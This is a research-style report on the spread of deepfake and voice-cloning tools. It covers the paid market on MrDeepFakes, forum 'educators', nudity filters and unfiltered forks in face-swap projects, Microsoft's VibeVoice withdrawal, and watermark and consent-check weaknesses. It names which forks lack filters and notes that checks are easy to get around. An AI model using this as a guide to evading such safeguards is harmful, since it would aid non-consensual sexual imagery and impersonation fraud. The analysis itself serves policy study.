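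The project's leaders refused to help anyone making pornographic deepfakes and banned people who asked. They applied the rule even to users who said they had consent, because moderators could not check. One leader still learned of pornographic uses from crash reports. He could not stop those users, so he used their reports to improve the software, which meant they contributed to the project even though it refused to support them.

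The public rules also protected the project's reputation. Google had removed the project from search results, GitHub had put its page behind a login, and Discord had banned members. One leader removed pornographic images from old GitHub discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login requirement. The leaders thought it unfair that a rival project, which linked to a pornographic site for support, had apparently escaped such treatment. That description fits DeepFaceLab, which GitHub did act against in August 2024.

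### How well the arguments hold up

The GPL restricts the project's leaders less than they thought. They cannot forbid a use or stop others from deleting a filter, but they can include a filter or a watermark in their own version. Widder and colleagues also point out that the current leaders helped choose the licence, although changing it now would require the consent of many anonymous contributors.

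A programmer can remove a safeguard from open-source code, but most users are not programmers. One interviewee thought that a restriction would stop many people who make abusive pornography, because they care only about the result and only very good programmers could remove the restriction. But one good programmer can publish an altered version for everyone else.

Some evidence suggests that a restriction can have an effect even when people find ways around it. In May 2022 Google banned people from training deepfakes on Colab, a service that lets them use Google's computers, partly for free. Members of MrDeepFakes soon shared ways around the ban, but some were still reporting interruptions long afterwards, and help with alternative services was harder to find. Han and colleagues conclude that such bans raise the cost of making deepfakes and may put off less capable creators. Their evidence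 is anecdotal, and they did not count people who gave up. Google could also keep adjusting its ban because Colab runs on Google's computers, whereas a downloaded program runs on the user's.

The interviewees' claim that the technology was inevitable is stronger for the long run than for 2022. Liu told VICE that year that no method except DeepFaceLab could produce stable, high-quality video. He had worked on the software and so had reason to praise it, but if he was right, its users would not have found an equal substitute then. By late 2023 forum members had linked to 141 GitHub repositories, including 60 connected to academic papers and 17 newer programs that needed little data about the target, though these groups may overlap. Stopping one project might well have delayed realistic fakes without preventing them, and a delay still matters to the people who would have been targeted in the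 meantime.

Refusing support did little to stop abuse while MrDeepFakes was available. On the forum, 81% of question threads received a reply, with a median wait of 3.4 hours. Newcomers, with accounts less than 45 days old, started 39% of those threads. Han and colleagues conclude that denying support is not a viable response to abuse, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that one project's refusal has little effect when another project sends its users to a forum that will help. Nobody has tested what would happen if all the main projects refused.

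Some interviewees also argued that the spread of deepfakes would teach people not to trust video. Even if this is correct, it would only reduce deception, and sexual fakes do harm when viewers know they are fake.

### What buyers paid for on MrDeepFakes

As MrDeepFakes grew, requests became more commercial. By late 2023 it had 830 requests that offered payment and 411 that did not. Of the paid requests, 95% got a reply, compared with 73% of the unpaid ones, and the median wait was 16 hours instead of five days. Buyers and sellers usually agreed the price in private, so Han and colleagues found only 58 posts with usable prices. These averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 for a one-minute video to $1,500, a moderator's estimate for a scene he thought needed a professional effects artist.

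Buyers could not easily enforce these deals, so they relied on reputation. Some asked sellers for examples of past work, and 488 members had a "verified" badge that let them sell downloads and skip the site's moderation. To get the badge, a member had to describe how they made their fakes, show evidence that they had the data or software, and have at least three videos on the site. A moderator warned buyers that fakes costing $10 to $50 could not be good, but he sold fakes himself and so had an interest in keeping prices up.

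The site's rules on targets were less effective than its rules on sellers. MrDeepFakes officially allowed deepfakes only of celebrities with large followings, but 271 of the 1,942 people who appeared most often fell well below its thresholds. Two buyers asked for deepfakes of people they knew personally, and verified creators offered to make them.

The money went to people who used the software, and no source shows how much of it, if any, reached the developers through donations. The market may have helped DeepFaceLab indirectly, because some sellers wrote guides for beginners. Widespread use does not prove that the sellers earned much. Han and colleagues found that 20% of the 292 Bitcoin addresses on video pages had received at least $1,000, but could not tell which payments were for deepfakes.

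### Whether members wanted to deceive

Han and colleagues closely read 263 of the paid requests on MrDeepFakes and found that 12% explicitly asked for high quality, which usually meant high resolution or a realistic result. Only 2% mentioned speed. Members praised good creators as artists and sometimes called a finished video a "masterpiece". They criticised programs that failed on complicated scenes, such as when the face turns sideways or something moves in front of it.

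None of this required viewers to believe that the video was real. Timmerman and colleagues read 148 threads in the forum's general discussion section and found that whenever members raised fraud or deception, they opposed it. Some had ethical reasons, and others feared that it would lead to stricter laws. Members also advised each other to put disclaimers on their videos to avoid accusations of spreading disinformation. Similarly, in the 2022 interviews, one hobbyist told Widder and colleagues that if he ever achieved undetectable realism, he would make a big fuss about it, which would reveal that the video was fake.

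The public discussions therefore suggest that most members wanted their fakes to look good but did not need them to pass as real. But these discussions leave out private messages, where members arranged most of their sales. Politicians, business executives, journalists and religious figures, whose likenesses could be useful for deception, made up 22% of the people listed in the faceset section, though their threads averaged 720 views, compared with 1,246 for entertainers and other celebrities.

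Some buyers who wanted a fake to look good also had harmful motives. One said a fake might "humble" a woman he thought had a big ego, and another offered "bonus points" for making the scene rough or painful. Neither aim depended on deceiving anybody, and interested sellers replied to both buyers.

Other people can also use more realistic face swaps. On a later DeepFaceLab page, the developers list a related program, DeepFaceLive, that swaps faces during streams and video calls, where the person on the other end may not know. One leader in the 2022 study was somewhat reassured because he thought most deepfakes were poor enough to recognise without a label. But he and the other leaders were working to improve the quality of deepfakes, so this protection was unlikely to last.

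### Forums after MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes closed in 2025, but people can still get technical help on general-purpose sites. For *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues collected 282,154 posts from a recurring 4chan thread and 78,308 from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content. The posts date from 9 June to 21 November 2025, after which the 4chan group moved to the board that Cui and colleagues later studied. Medeiros and colleagues analysed only text and used software to label the 4chan posts after checking a sample by hand.

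About 75% of requests for resources on the 4chan thread were for things such as models, LoRAs and prompts, which people could use to make images themselves. Guides that members reposted with each new thread linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities, and none of men. These LoRAs are similar to the free facesets on MrDeepFakes, but they save the user more work because they are already trained.

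Medeiros and colleagues call people who share tools or answer technical questions "educators". Educators wrote only 1.3% of the 4chan posts, but may have helped to turn spectators into creators. Of 71 named users who began in another role and later posted their own fakes, 40 had contact with an educator first. This does not prove the contact caused the change, since people who already plan to make fakes are more likely to ask for instructions. Named users wrote only about 4% of the posts, so the anonymous majority may behave differently.

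Most requests for fake images on the thread probably went unfulfilled, which may have pushed people to learn to make their own or to pay for an app. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 0.4% of requests received an image, while Cui and colleagues, using face matching, put the rate at 22.6%. The two studies cover different boards and months, but the difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Medeiros and colleagues counted a request as answered only if someone replied to it directly, and their software often missed the relevant labels, so their figure is probably much too low.

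4chan users preferred tools they could run and adapt themselves. Almost 90% of reactions to shared LoRAs were positive, whereas 30% of reactions to links for paid nudification services were negative. On Reddit, people posted about paid services more often, but much of this was advertising. Two-thirds of the posts that mentioned a paid app included a referral link, and users could earn credits by bringing in customers. The number of mentions is therefore poor evidence of what users liked.

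Mentions of tools on the 4chan thread rose briefly in July and August 2025. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's May ban on models of real people may have pushed users to the thread. The data begin after the ban, so the rise can't be compared with activity before it. One user did write that members had started making private LoRAs because of the ban, which gives the explanation some support.

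DeepFaceLab's developers took part in the forum where their users met, but the developers of the underlying models seem not to have taken part in the thread. Medeiros and colleagues identified six kinds of participant there, none of them model developers, though a developer could have posted anonymously. This suggests that forums can spread a tool widely even when its developers have no contact with them.

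## Content filters and forks in one-click face-swap tools

The project leaders whom Widder and colleagues interviewed rejected a nudity filter because they expected users to delete it or switch to a fork without one. Several later face-swap projects included a filter, so their histories offer some evidence of whether users do this. An earlier case, DeepNude, involved a watermark rather than a filter.

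### DeepNude and its stamp

DeepNude was an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude picture. Its makers called the marks it put on pictures a safety measure, but they charged customers for a smaller mark. According to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*, the free version put large watermarks over each picture, and the paid version put a small "fake" stamp in a corner. The paid version cost $50, according to a blog post by the technology company Cisco.

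In June 2019 the news site Motherboard reported on the DeepNude app, and its makers withdrew it after a public outcry. They said they had "greatly underestimated" demand, the news agency AFP reported in *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019). They reasoned that if 500,000 people used the app, the probability of misuse would be too high, even with watermarks. They offered refunds and asked people not to share their copies, though they expected that some would.

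The Register (2019) reported that by 2 July programmers were taking DeepNude apart or writing their own versions, and posting the results on GitHub. The app downloaded its 2.1-gigabyte trained model from a server after installation. That server was already offline, so the installer alone would have been useless. But everyone who had already installed the app had the model on their computer, and the copies on file-sharing networks included it.

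GitHub removed the code by 9 July, citing its rule against pornographic content. A spokesperson told Motherboard that the company did not search for such projects but did investigate reports of abuse, according to a copy of the story on Canal Meio. Thalen (2019), in *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos*, found that copies kept spreading on other sites.

The stamp was a weak safeguard. The two versions marked their output differently, so the program probably added the stamp as a final step, which programmers who rebuilt the app could leave out. Thalen and Cisco both describe the copies, but neither says whether the copies kept the stamp. Cisco judged that without it the pictures could pass as real to the human eye, though not under forensic analysis, and warned that anyone with the code could train it on more pictures to improve the results.

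### roop

Roop, a free program published on GitHub in May 2023, swaps faces in video with InsightFace's InSwapper model, which needs only one photo of a face. Its author, s0md3v, called it a hobby project for learning about AI on an early version of its page. He included a check that blocked inappropriate media, such as nudity. He told users to get consent from anyone whose face they used and not to hide that the result was a deepfake.

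Users seem to have asked mostly for help with installation. The maintainers (the people who run a project and decide which changes to accept) announced that they would close such threads "without ceremony" because there were too many to handle. They planned to improve the quality of the faces and to let users swap one chosen face or several at once.

Roop's author ended the project within months. In his first closing notice, a copy of which is on GitHub (*Roop*), he wrote that a developer with write access had added a "problematic video" to the project's documentation while he was on a break in July and August 2023. Nobody told him for two weeks. He called it a breach of trust and wrote that he did not want to oversee software "with such ethical issues". In a later notice he mentioned only a lack of interest and time. Roop's filter could not have prevented this, since a developer he had trusted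 with the project added the video.

The code for roop remained available after the project closed. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects, recorded 29,760 stars and 6,742 forks for roop in May 2025. It also recorded 2,416 stars by December 2024 for a fork that continued roop's development. The fork's developer describes it as an "evolved" version with a web server and many additions, without mentioning filters.

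Another fork, which openly offered roop for NSFW use, had only 91 stars when Ecosyste.ms last checked it in 2023, but it helped to produce Deep-Live-Cam, the most popular program of this kind. Deep-Live-Cam's developer, Kenneth Estanislao, had forked an earlier project of his own from it, according to that project's GitHub page. He archived the earlier project in May 2024, but in Deep-Live-Cam's credits he still thanks the fork's author for the "open version of roop".

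### FaceFusion

FaceFusion is a larger face-swapping program that its maintainers still develop. It had 26,198 stars in January 2026. The program stops when it finds sexual content. Its *FAQ* answers six questions, including two about getting sharper faces and one about why the program halts after it has finished analysing a file. The maintainers answer the last of these by saying that they don't allow NSFW content "due to ethical considerations". Users evidently ran into the filter often enough for the maintainers to write an answer, though the wording of the question suggests that some did not know the filter existed.

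The maintainers were much more willing to meet the demand for quality. FaceFusion's maintainers write that InsightFace withheld sharper versions of InSwapper for ethical reasons, though the company also had a commercial reason, since it sells them. The maintainers added a feature called "pixel boost" to work around the free version's 128-pixel limit. They also refused to process nudity, but the two decisions can be consistent because film-makers need sharp faces too.

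Face-swap projects also adopt each other's quality improvements, whatever their content rules. FaceFusion's developers have published their own swap models, HyperSwap, whose file names suggest a face resolution of 256 by 256 pixels. ReActor, another face-swap project, added support for them, according to *github Gourieff/ComfyUI-ReActor v0.6.2*. ReActor also supports models from ReSwapper, a project that aims to reproduce InSwapper and publishes its training code.

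Keeping FaceFusion's filter effective has taken repeated work. A user called Tak23 wrote on DEV Community, a site for programmers, that version 3.2.0 had updated the detection of sexual content, but that they had already found a way around it. They asked other members whether it would be acceptable to publish the workaround.

A copied project can keep the original's filter. Someone on Hugging Face claimed that users of an unofficial online copy of FaceFusion hosted there could see each other's sexual images. The person running the copy replied in *Legal issue(s)* that the program blurred sexual material and that they had installed it without changing the code. They blamed a fault in the site's memory or possibly a troll. The copy appears to have been unusual, since hardly any of the demos that Bouchaud and Semenzin audited on Hugging Face had a filter.

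### ReActor's removal and return

ReActor adds face swapping to image generators. Its developer, known as Gourieff, forked it from roop's extension for a popular Stable Diffusion interface (*Gourieff sd-webui-reactor Discussions*, GitHub). The original extension had a built-in check, which ReActor did not keep. In June 2024, ReActor's GitHub page advertised that it had no NSFW filter.

Gourieff also made a version for ComfyUI, a program in which users build an image by connecting blocks called nodes. According to the notes for one update, users could now blend several photographs of a person into one face file, for a more accurate likeness, "due to popular demand." This is unusually direct evidence that users influenced the software, though the request had nothing to do with filters.

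The ComfyUI version had about 1,780 stars and received its last update on 6 January 2025, according to RunComfy's *ReActor Node for ComfyUI*. GitHub, which had adopted a rule on synthetic media tools in 2024, then blocked it. By March 2025 Gourieff had published a replacement there. A copy of its page in ComfyDeploy's *How comfyui-reactor-node works in ComfyUI* describes it as "based on blocked ReActor", with an added nudity detector. Gourieff added the detector "to not violate GitHub rules", according to the update notes. He had previously advertised the lack of such a safeguard.

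Amal, who wrote about using ReActor, had problems with the version that included the checker and preferred the original, which was still available from another host. This is only one user's experience, but it shows that a version with a filter can lose users who just want one that works.

Ecosyste.ms also lists 95 recent issues and pull requests for the new version, covering about eight months. An issue is a public thread in which users report a fault or ask for a feature, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. Most of the titles are about failed installations, crashes and error messages. Five clearly concern the nudity detector, and the maintainer accepted two of these, which repaired a startup error and delayed downloading the detector until the program needed it. The other three were:

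- a proposal to remove the detector, which is closed;
- a change to the file that contains the filter, which the maintainer rejected;
- a proposal to let users set the detector's threshold, which was still open.

Three more threads asked for higher-resolution faces, so users publicly requested sharper output about as often as changes to the filter. The list probably understates opposition to the filter, because people who wanted the old version could get it elsewhere, and anyone who knew why GitHub had blocked the project had reason to be discreet. Four other threads reported black pictures or a black screen. It is unclear from their titles whether the detector was blocking harmless pictures or something else had failed.

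### Deep-Live-Cam

Deep-Live-Cam can swap faces in live video, as fraudsters do on video calls. Estanislao created its repository in September 2023. In August 2024 it spread on social media with clips of a user wearing the faces of George Clooney, J.D. Vance and others, and it briefly reached first place on GitHub's list of trending projects. According to Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub*, it combined several existing packages, including InSwapper, under a new interface. Its success therefore owed more to convenience than to a new method of swapping faces.

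The project's short description once ended with the word "uncensored", which several lists of AI tools still repeat. By November 2024 the developers had dropped the word and wrote that a built-in check prevented the program from processing nudity, graphic content and sensitive material such as war footage. But on the same page, which Ecosyste.ms copied, they listed the nudity filter among the options that users could switch on. If the filter was off by default, it stopped hardly anyone who wanted to process nudity, and those users had little need for an unfiltered fork.

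A later copy of the Deep-Live-Cam page still describes the check but no longer lists the option. The developers may have made the check permanent or just stopped offering the switch. In November 2026 the project's dependencies still included a library for recognising nudity, but this doesn't show whether the program uses it on every picture.

The Deep-Live-Cam developers made only a weak commitment to watermarks. They wrote that they "may shut down the project or add watermarks if legally required", so they tied watermarks to a future law and could still respond to it by shutting down instead. The developer of roop had made the same promise for his web-interface extension, according to a summary in SourcePulse's *sd-webui-roop by s0md3v*, and the Deep-Live-Cam developers probably reused the wording along with the rest of the disclaimer. In the meantime, they asked users to get consent and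 label the results themselves.

Other parts of the page gave users reasons not to label anything. The developers suggested using the program to "surprise people on Omegle", a site that paired strangers for video chats. In November 2024 they presented a test on Deepware, a deepfake detection website, as a benchmark. Another copy of the page includes the claim "Nearly 0% detection!", which the later copy does not contain. One result from one detector is weak evidence of how detectable the output is. A detection score can also be a rough measure of realism, but developers who put it under "benchmarks" presumably thought it would attract users. This is the clearest sign in the four projects of an appeal to demand for undetectable output.

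In November 2024, the developers publicly planned to load models faster, swap live video faster and offer a web version. They had already added support for several faces at once. Their plans did not include watermarks or changes to the filter. Users had opened 1,054 issues by November 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, but the developers had asked people to take installation problems to Discord first, so some of what users wanted never reached the public threads.

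Deep-Live-Cam's developers also offer a ready-made version for people without technical skills, which they describe as 60 days ahead of the open-source code. These users are unlikely to change a filter themselves, so the settings chosen by whoever packages the program matter more to them than whether the code can be modified.

### How many people a filter stops

An example with invented numbers shows why the ease of switching matters so much. Suppose a face-swap tool has 10,000 users, and 3,000 of them want output that a new filter blocks. If an unfiltered fork is easy to find and install, 80% of the 3,000 might move to it. That is 2,400 people, so the filter stops 600. If the fork is harder to get and only 20% move, the filter stops 2,400. The number of people stopped is

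N × d × (1 − s)

where N is the number of users, d is the share who want the blocked output and s is the share of those people who switch.

The claim that filters are pointless depends on s being close to 1. The records of these four projects don't contain a figure for s, but they suggest what raises or lowers it. It is higher when a maintainer publishes an unfiltered original on another site and users recommend it. It is lower when users depend on a ready-made package, or when a developer keeps changing the filter so that people who get around it have to start again. In the first days after a filter appears, perhaps only programmers can avoid it, but s may rise quickly once one of them publishes an easy workaround.

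The number of people a filter stops can also be a poor guide to how much abuse it prevents, because some users, like the named providers on 4chan, make far more images than others. Suppose that, with the harder fork, the 600 people who switch are the most committed and would make 50 images each, while the 2,400 who give up would have made five each. The filter then stops 80% of the people but only 12,000 of 42,000 images, or about 29%. People who never switch can also get around the filter by asking a provider to make images for them.

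If the filter wrongly blocks the work of 2% of the other 7,000 users, 140 people have a legitimate reason to switch to the unfiltered fork. They may also report faults and improve the fork, making it better for everyone who uses it. A filter that rarely blocks ordinary work by mistake therefore reduces annoyance and also leaves the fork with fewer legitimate users.

### What stars and forks can show

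Deep-Live-Cam had 39,728 stars in November 2024, 76,348 in January 2026 and 98,186 by mid-November 2026. Interest was large and kept growing after the developers dropped the word "uncensored". This growth is not evidence that users were indifferent to filters, because the filter was optional at that point, according to the project's own page.

The star count is also a poor measure of how many people run the program. Between January and November 2026, Deep-Live-Cam gained nearly 22,000 stars, yet only 47 people opened an issue in the past year. Some users surely got help on Discord or had no problems. But many of the stars probably came from people who saw the program in a video or on the trending list, and the developers thank users who made the project "go viral" by giving it stars.

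Forks are slightly better evidence because they copy the code, but most probably remain unchanged. Deep-Live-Cam had 14,329 forks in November 2026, while only 255 people had ever proposed a change to the project. Programmers normally make a fork before proposing a change, so some forks exist only to contribute to the original. The total doesn't separate these from abandoned copies or from forks altered to remove a filter.

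GitHub records which project a fork came from, which is good evidence of descent. These records show that Estanislao's earlier project came from an unfiltered copy of roop, and that ReActor came from a roop extension that had a filter. The records are incomplete because a developer can copy code into a new repository without using the fork button, and GitHub does not count copies on other sites. When GitHub blocks a project, its stars also disappear from the totals.

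Filtered and unfiltered versions are difficult to compare by star counts. RunComfy lists 1,780 stars for the old ReActor node, while SourcePulse's *sd-webui-reactor-sfw by Gourieff* lists 263 for a filtered version by the same developer. But the two work with different programs, and the filtered version is newer. A fair comparison would need active user counts for both versions on the same dates, before and after the filter appeared.

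Neither number shows what people made with a program. A visual effects artist and someone who makes fake nudes of classmates can each add at most one star. Evidence of misuse has to come from the output or from the people involved, as when researchers trace an image to the model that made it or police examine a suspect's computer. Even repositories with very harmful purposes may attract few stars. In January 2026 Ecosyste.ms listed two repositories, with 10 and 8 stars, that used Deep-Live-Cam's name and were advertised as able to defeat identity checks. The same list included a "deep fake activator" of less than 2 kilobytes, too small to contain a working face-swap program. It had 106 stars, 15 more than the unfiltered copy of roop that led to Estanislao's earlier project.

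## Voice cloning tools released with limits and copied without them

Nudity filters don't stop fake phone calls, so the developers of voice cloners limit their tools in other ways. Some of these limits last only if the people who copy the tool choose to keep them, while others survive copying because the developers never published the part that a copier would need.

### How developers limit a voice cloner

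The strictest limit is to withhold part or all of the tool. Developers of a zero-shot cloner can publish everything except the speaker encoder, so users can generate speech but can't add a new voice. They usually supply a few fixed voices as precomputed numbers. Developers can also keep the whole model private, as *Alania-2* (2026) did with its Turkish text-to-speech system.

A spoken disclaimer is a sentence in the audio, such as "This segment was generated by AI". Listeners can notice it without software, but it spoils an audiobook or a game character's lines, so honest users have reason to dislike it too. A hidden audio watermark doesn't spoil the audio, but detecting it requires matching software, which someone who answers a scam call usually doesn't have.

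In a consent recording, the speaker reads a statement aloud and the software compares that voice with the one to be cloned. The *Alania-2* team requires a live reading and a voice match for its "professional" clones, which involve extra training on the speaker's recordings. For instant clones, it only asks users to declare that they have consent, and it admits that nothing else prevents misuse. A consent check, like a nudity filter, is much weaker in a tool that people run on their own computers.

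### What Microsoft released and withdrew

Microsoft's research division published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. The model turns a script into a conversation of up to 90 minutes with up to four speakers, and can copy each voice from a recording. Its two main versions were built on language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights.

Microsoft put a spoken disclaimer and a hidden watermark into every audio file, according to a copy of its description in Jinstudio's *VibeVoice-1.5B*. The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* also reported both when the model was released. Microsoft ruled out using the model for live calls, passing off its output as a genuine recording, and cloning a person's voice without explicit, recorded consent.

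These safeguards were probably weaker than they sound. Microsoft wrote that it logged requests to spot abuse, but it probably could not log what people did with a downloaded model on their own computers. It also released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and republish the software, so it could do little to enforce its list of banned uses.

The original repository was gone by 4 September, ten days after the release. The next day Microsoft put the page back without the speech-generating code. Microsoft explained in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It also replaced the installation instructions in the documentation with "Disabled due to widespread misuse" (copy in *VibeVoice-TTS*).

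Microsoft did not describe the misuse. It may have found people impersonating others, but because it had released VibeVoice for research only, even a harmless commercial podcast would have gone against its stated intent. The notice is good evidence that the company was worried, but not that anyone had used the model for fraud.

Microsoft's account of the withdrawal later changed. In a copy of the page from about December 2025, kept by ivanrdg in *VibeVoice*, Microsoft said it had disabled the repository until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". It could hardly have met that condition while other people had copies of the code. In the current notice, Microsoft says only that it removed the code.

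### What the withdrawal achieved

VibeVoice remained available after the withdrawal. The maintainers of vibevoice-community (2025), a fork on GitHub, backed it up on 4 September, before Microsoft had explained its decision. They used the MIT-licensed code, so they did not need Microsoft's permission. They also added fine-tuning for new languages and voices.

Users had already asked for that feature. One of the first threads on the Hugging Face discussion page for Microsoft's smaller model was called "Training code", and it received 27 reactions, more than any other. Users later asked about fine-tuning for other languages. Demand may have influenced the fork, since users asked for the feature first, but its maintainers may have wanted it themselves.

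None of the thread titles mentions the disclaimer or the watermark. Most are about getting the model to run on different computers or in different programs, and one is about whether it can clone voices. The thread with the most replies (30) is about the deleted repository. People who wanted to remove the safeguards had little reason to ask on Microsoft's own page, but the public demand was mainly for access.

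By August 2026, an account called vibevoice had also republished the larger model, with instructions for cloning a voice. The account kept Microsoft's warnings and Microsoft's statement that every file contained a disclaimer and a watermark. That statement is weak evidence of what the copy does, because the account repeated it from Microsoft's text along with the claim about logging requests. The maintainers of the GitHub fork mention neither safeguard on their page. Copies of VibeVoice clearly survived, but it is less clear how many lack the original disclaimer and watermark.

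Microsoft was still distributing the smaller model on its Hugging Face page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, in August 2026, a year after uploading it. In July, the model's listing in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* showed a count of 35,100, apparently recent downloads. Jinstudio's copy had 13 downloads in a month, so most people probably still got the model from Microsoft.

Microsoft may have had a good reason to disable only the larger model. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports how closely the generated voices matched the originals, as scored by software, with higher scores for closer matches. In long conversations, the larger model scored 0.692 and the smaller one 0.548. However, Microsoft did not give this as its reason, and the smaller model scored 0.689 on short English clips.

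The clearest effect of the withdrawal was inconvenience. Users complained about broken links, the missing larger model and software that did not recognise VibeVoice. Some of these problems would have occurred anyway because the model was new. They were also temporary, since by August 2026 the copied model worked with a development version of Transformers, a widely used library for running AI models. Nobody published figures on misuse before and after September 2025, so the number of people who gave up is unknown, as it was in the earlier example of a filtered tool and its fork.

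### Later versions that can do less

Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime on 3 December 2025. It starts speaking in about 300 milliseconds but supports only one speaker. Users cannot supply a recording for it to copy. Microsoft provided the voices as precomputed numbers, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks", and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. It later added experimental voices in nine languages.

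The community fork supported the new model within a day. Its maintainers said cloning was not available "for now" because Microsoft had removed that ability from the model. Copying the files could not restore it. A skilled programmer might be able to train a replacement for the missing part, but people who want to clone a voice can more easily use the older VibeVoice or another open model.

In January 2026 Microsoft released a third kind of VibeVoice model, which turns speech into text and cannot imitate anyone. By July its count on Microsoft's Hugging Face page was 701,000 and the Realtime model's was 649,000, both far above the count for the older model, the only one remaining that could clone voices. This suggests that limits on cloning need not make a model unpopular, although the older model was at a disadvantage because Microsoft no longer published the code for running it.

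### Chatterbox and its watermark

Resemble AI's open model Chatterbox lets users clone any voice, but the software adds a hidden watermark called PerTh to everything it generates, even when it runs on a user's own computer. A version released in June 2026 covers 25 languages (Jin, 2026, *Chatterbox Multilingual v3*). The company stopped selling voice generation to new customers that August and now sells deepfake detection (Ahmed, 2026, *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection*). Chatterbox is still free to download but no longer receives updates.

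The watermark is on by default, but the MIT licence allows people to modify the software. Resemble AI describes removing the mark as "explicitly against the intended use", but does not legally forbid it. A user, eugenc33, complained in *Watermark* that the mark was like carving initials into a free sandwich, and thought that developers should trust their own licence or not release the tool. Someone from the company replied that the mark would be a problem only for fraudsters, and that people who disliked it should not use the software. The user's objection resembles that of the face-swap developers who thought it wrong to force restrictions on people.

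Some users keep the watermark. *BanglaBox* (2026) adapted Chatterbox to Bangla, kept the watermark and listed it among its safeguards. Watermarked speech also appears to be common. *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) reports that a company selling a deepfake detector confirmed that its training data included large amounts of watermarked speech from Chatterbox and related models.

Neither example shows what share of users keep the mark. Most probably do, because they cannot hear it and removing it takes effort. Fraudsters have the most reason to remove it, so the mark could be missing from the cases that matter most even if a very high share of users keep it.

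The watermark's durability is also uncertain. Jin writes that it survives ordinary changes such as compression and phone transmission, and that software detects it almost every time in unaltered audio. But Resemble AI had not published systematic tests of whether it survives deliberate attempts to remove it. Müller and Debus cite a review of 22 audio watermarking schemes in which none survived every kind of interference. This is a fairly frank assessment, since Müller works with Resemble AI, which uses watermarking, as well as with the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC.

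Müller and Debus also found that a watermark can make detectors worse. They trained two copies of a detector on the same speech, but for one copy they added a PerTh watermark to every fake. That copy learned to rely on the mark. It missed 80% of fakes without a watermark, compared with 37% for the other copy. It also labelled 58% of genuine recordings as fake when the mark was added to them, compared with 0.3%. The problem largely disappeared when they trained the detector on real and fake speech both with and without the mark.

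The commercial detector was better at catching fakes. It recognised almost all of the synthetic clips with or without a watermark, so removing the mark would not have been enough to avoid detection. But after the researchers added the PerTh watermark to 100 genuine English recordings, it wrongly labelled 13 of them as fake, compared with 4 before. Someone could exploit this to discredit a real recording.

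### How convincing the voices are

Developers now describe synthetic speech as very hard to recognise, but their tests mostly measure how natural it sounds. Peng and colleagues asked 24 people to rate long conversations for how natural and human they sounded. The larger VibeVoice model averaged 3.71, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.55 and the voice company ElevenLabs' v3 alpha at 3.34. The gap between VibeVoice and Gemini is small compared with the spread in individual ratings, which varied by about a point around these averages. The comparison was also uneven because Gemini could not copy the voices the researchers supplied and used its own.

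The listeners did not rate any human recordings, and nobody asked them to tell real from fake. The ratings therefore show that an open model could match the best commercial ones in August 2025, but not how often it could fool people. A paid listener who hears six hours of podcasts also judges under very different conditions from a relative who hears a few seconds of a familiar voice on a poor phone line.

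Jin goes further and claims that people can no longer reliably recognise synthetic speech by ear in most languages. However, Jin's reported results come from software that transcribed 100 samples per language and counted the incorrect characters, which shows whether the speech is intelligible, not whether it sounds human. The error rate was 0.65% for English but 70.9% for Korean and 75.21% for Vietnamese, so the model can hardly have fooled listeners in those two languages. The claim is plausible for English, but Resemble AI also benefits from it, since the detection it sells is more useful if people can't trust their ears.

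### Consent checks in commercial products

A fraudster does not need an open model if commercial products are equally permissive. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo were the four products in Consumer Reports' March 2025 test that relied on users' own declarations, according to IT Brew. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that testers could easily use these products to clone a voice from publicly available audio. Descript's recorded consent statement was a better safeguard, but Consumer Reports found it easy to get around too.

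More than a year later, Speechify asked people recording a voice to read a set script. A consumer group and UCLA law students reported in Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) that the company did not check whether the recording matched the script. Users still had to tick a box declaring they had the right to use the voice. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and made it repeat the message of a fake robocall that had told people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. They also generated typical scam calls, including one from a distressed grandchild who needs bail money.

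The complaint is an argument for legal action, so it presents the company in the worst light, but the tests are good evidence that a consent check can look strict without confirming anything. They also weaken the case that open models are uniquely dangerous, at least when someone needs only one cloned voice and is willing to pay. Speechify offered cloning from $19 a month and required only an email address to open an account.

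### What the scam figures can and cannot show

The Consumer Federation of America cites figures from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, showing that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. A third of all fraud reports to the agency in 2025 were about such scams. The federation also cites FBI figures showing that losses to people impersonating government officials rose from $394 million in 2023 to almost $798 million in 2025.

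These figures include text messages, emails and calls in the scammer's own voice. They show how much money impersonation can bring in, but do not separate out cases that involved a cloned voice or an open-source cloning tool. The increase could reflect the spread of better voice cloners, but also a rise in ordinary scams or in how many people report them.

Scams are difficult to connect to particular tools. Victims may have no recording of the call, and even a recording may not reveal which software cloned the voice. If the victim recorded the call and the scammer left Chatterbox's watermark in place, investigators could identify the family of models that produced the voice, but not who used it.

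## Image and video models: why users gather around the less restricted ones

The developers of a face-swap program usually add a filter to a model that somebody else trained. Developers who train their own image or video model can restrict it earlier, when they choose its training pictures. A model trained on few nude pictures generates them badly, and users can't fix that by switching off a filter. They can train the model further or stay with an older or rival model that has fewer restrictions.

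### The adoption loop

Add-ons tie users to a base model because a LoRA works only with the model its creator trained it on or a closely related one. Someone who has collected fifty LoRAs for one model can't use them after switching to an unrelated one. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found that add-ons made up 94% of the files on Civitai and complete models only about 4%.

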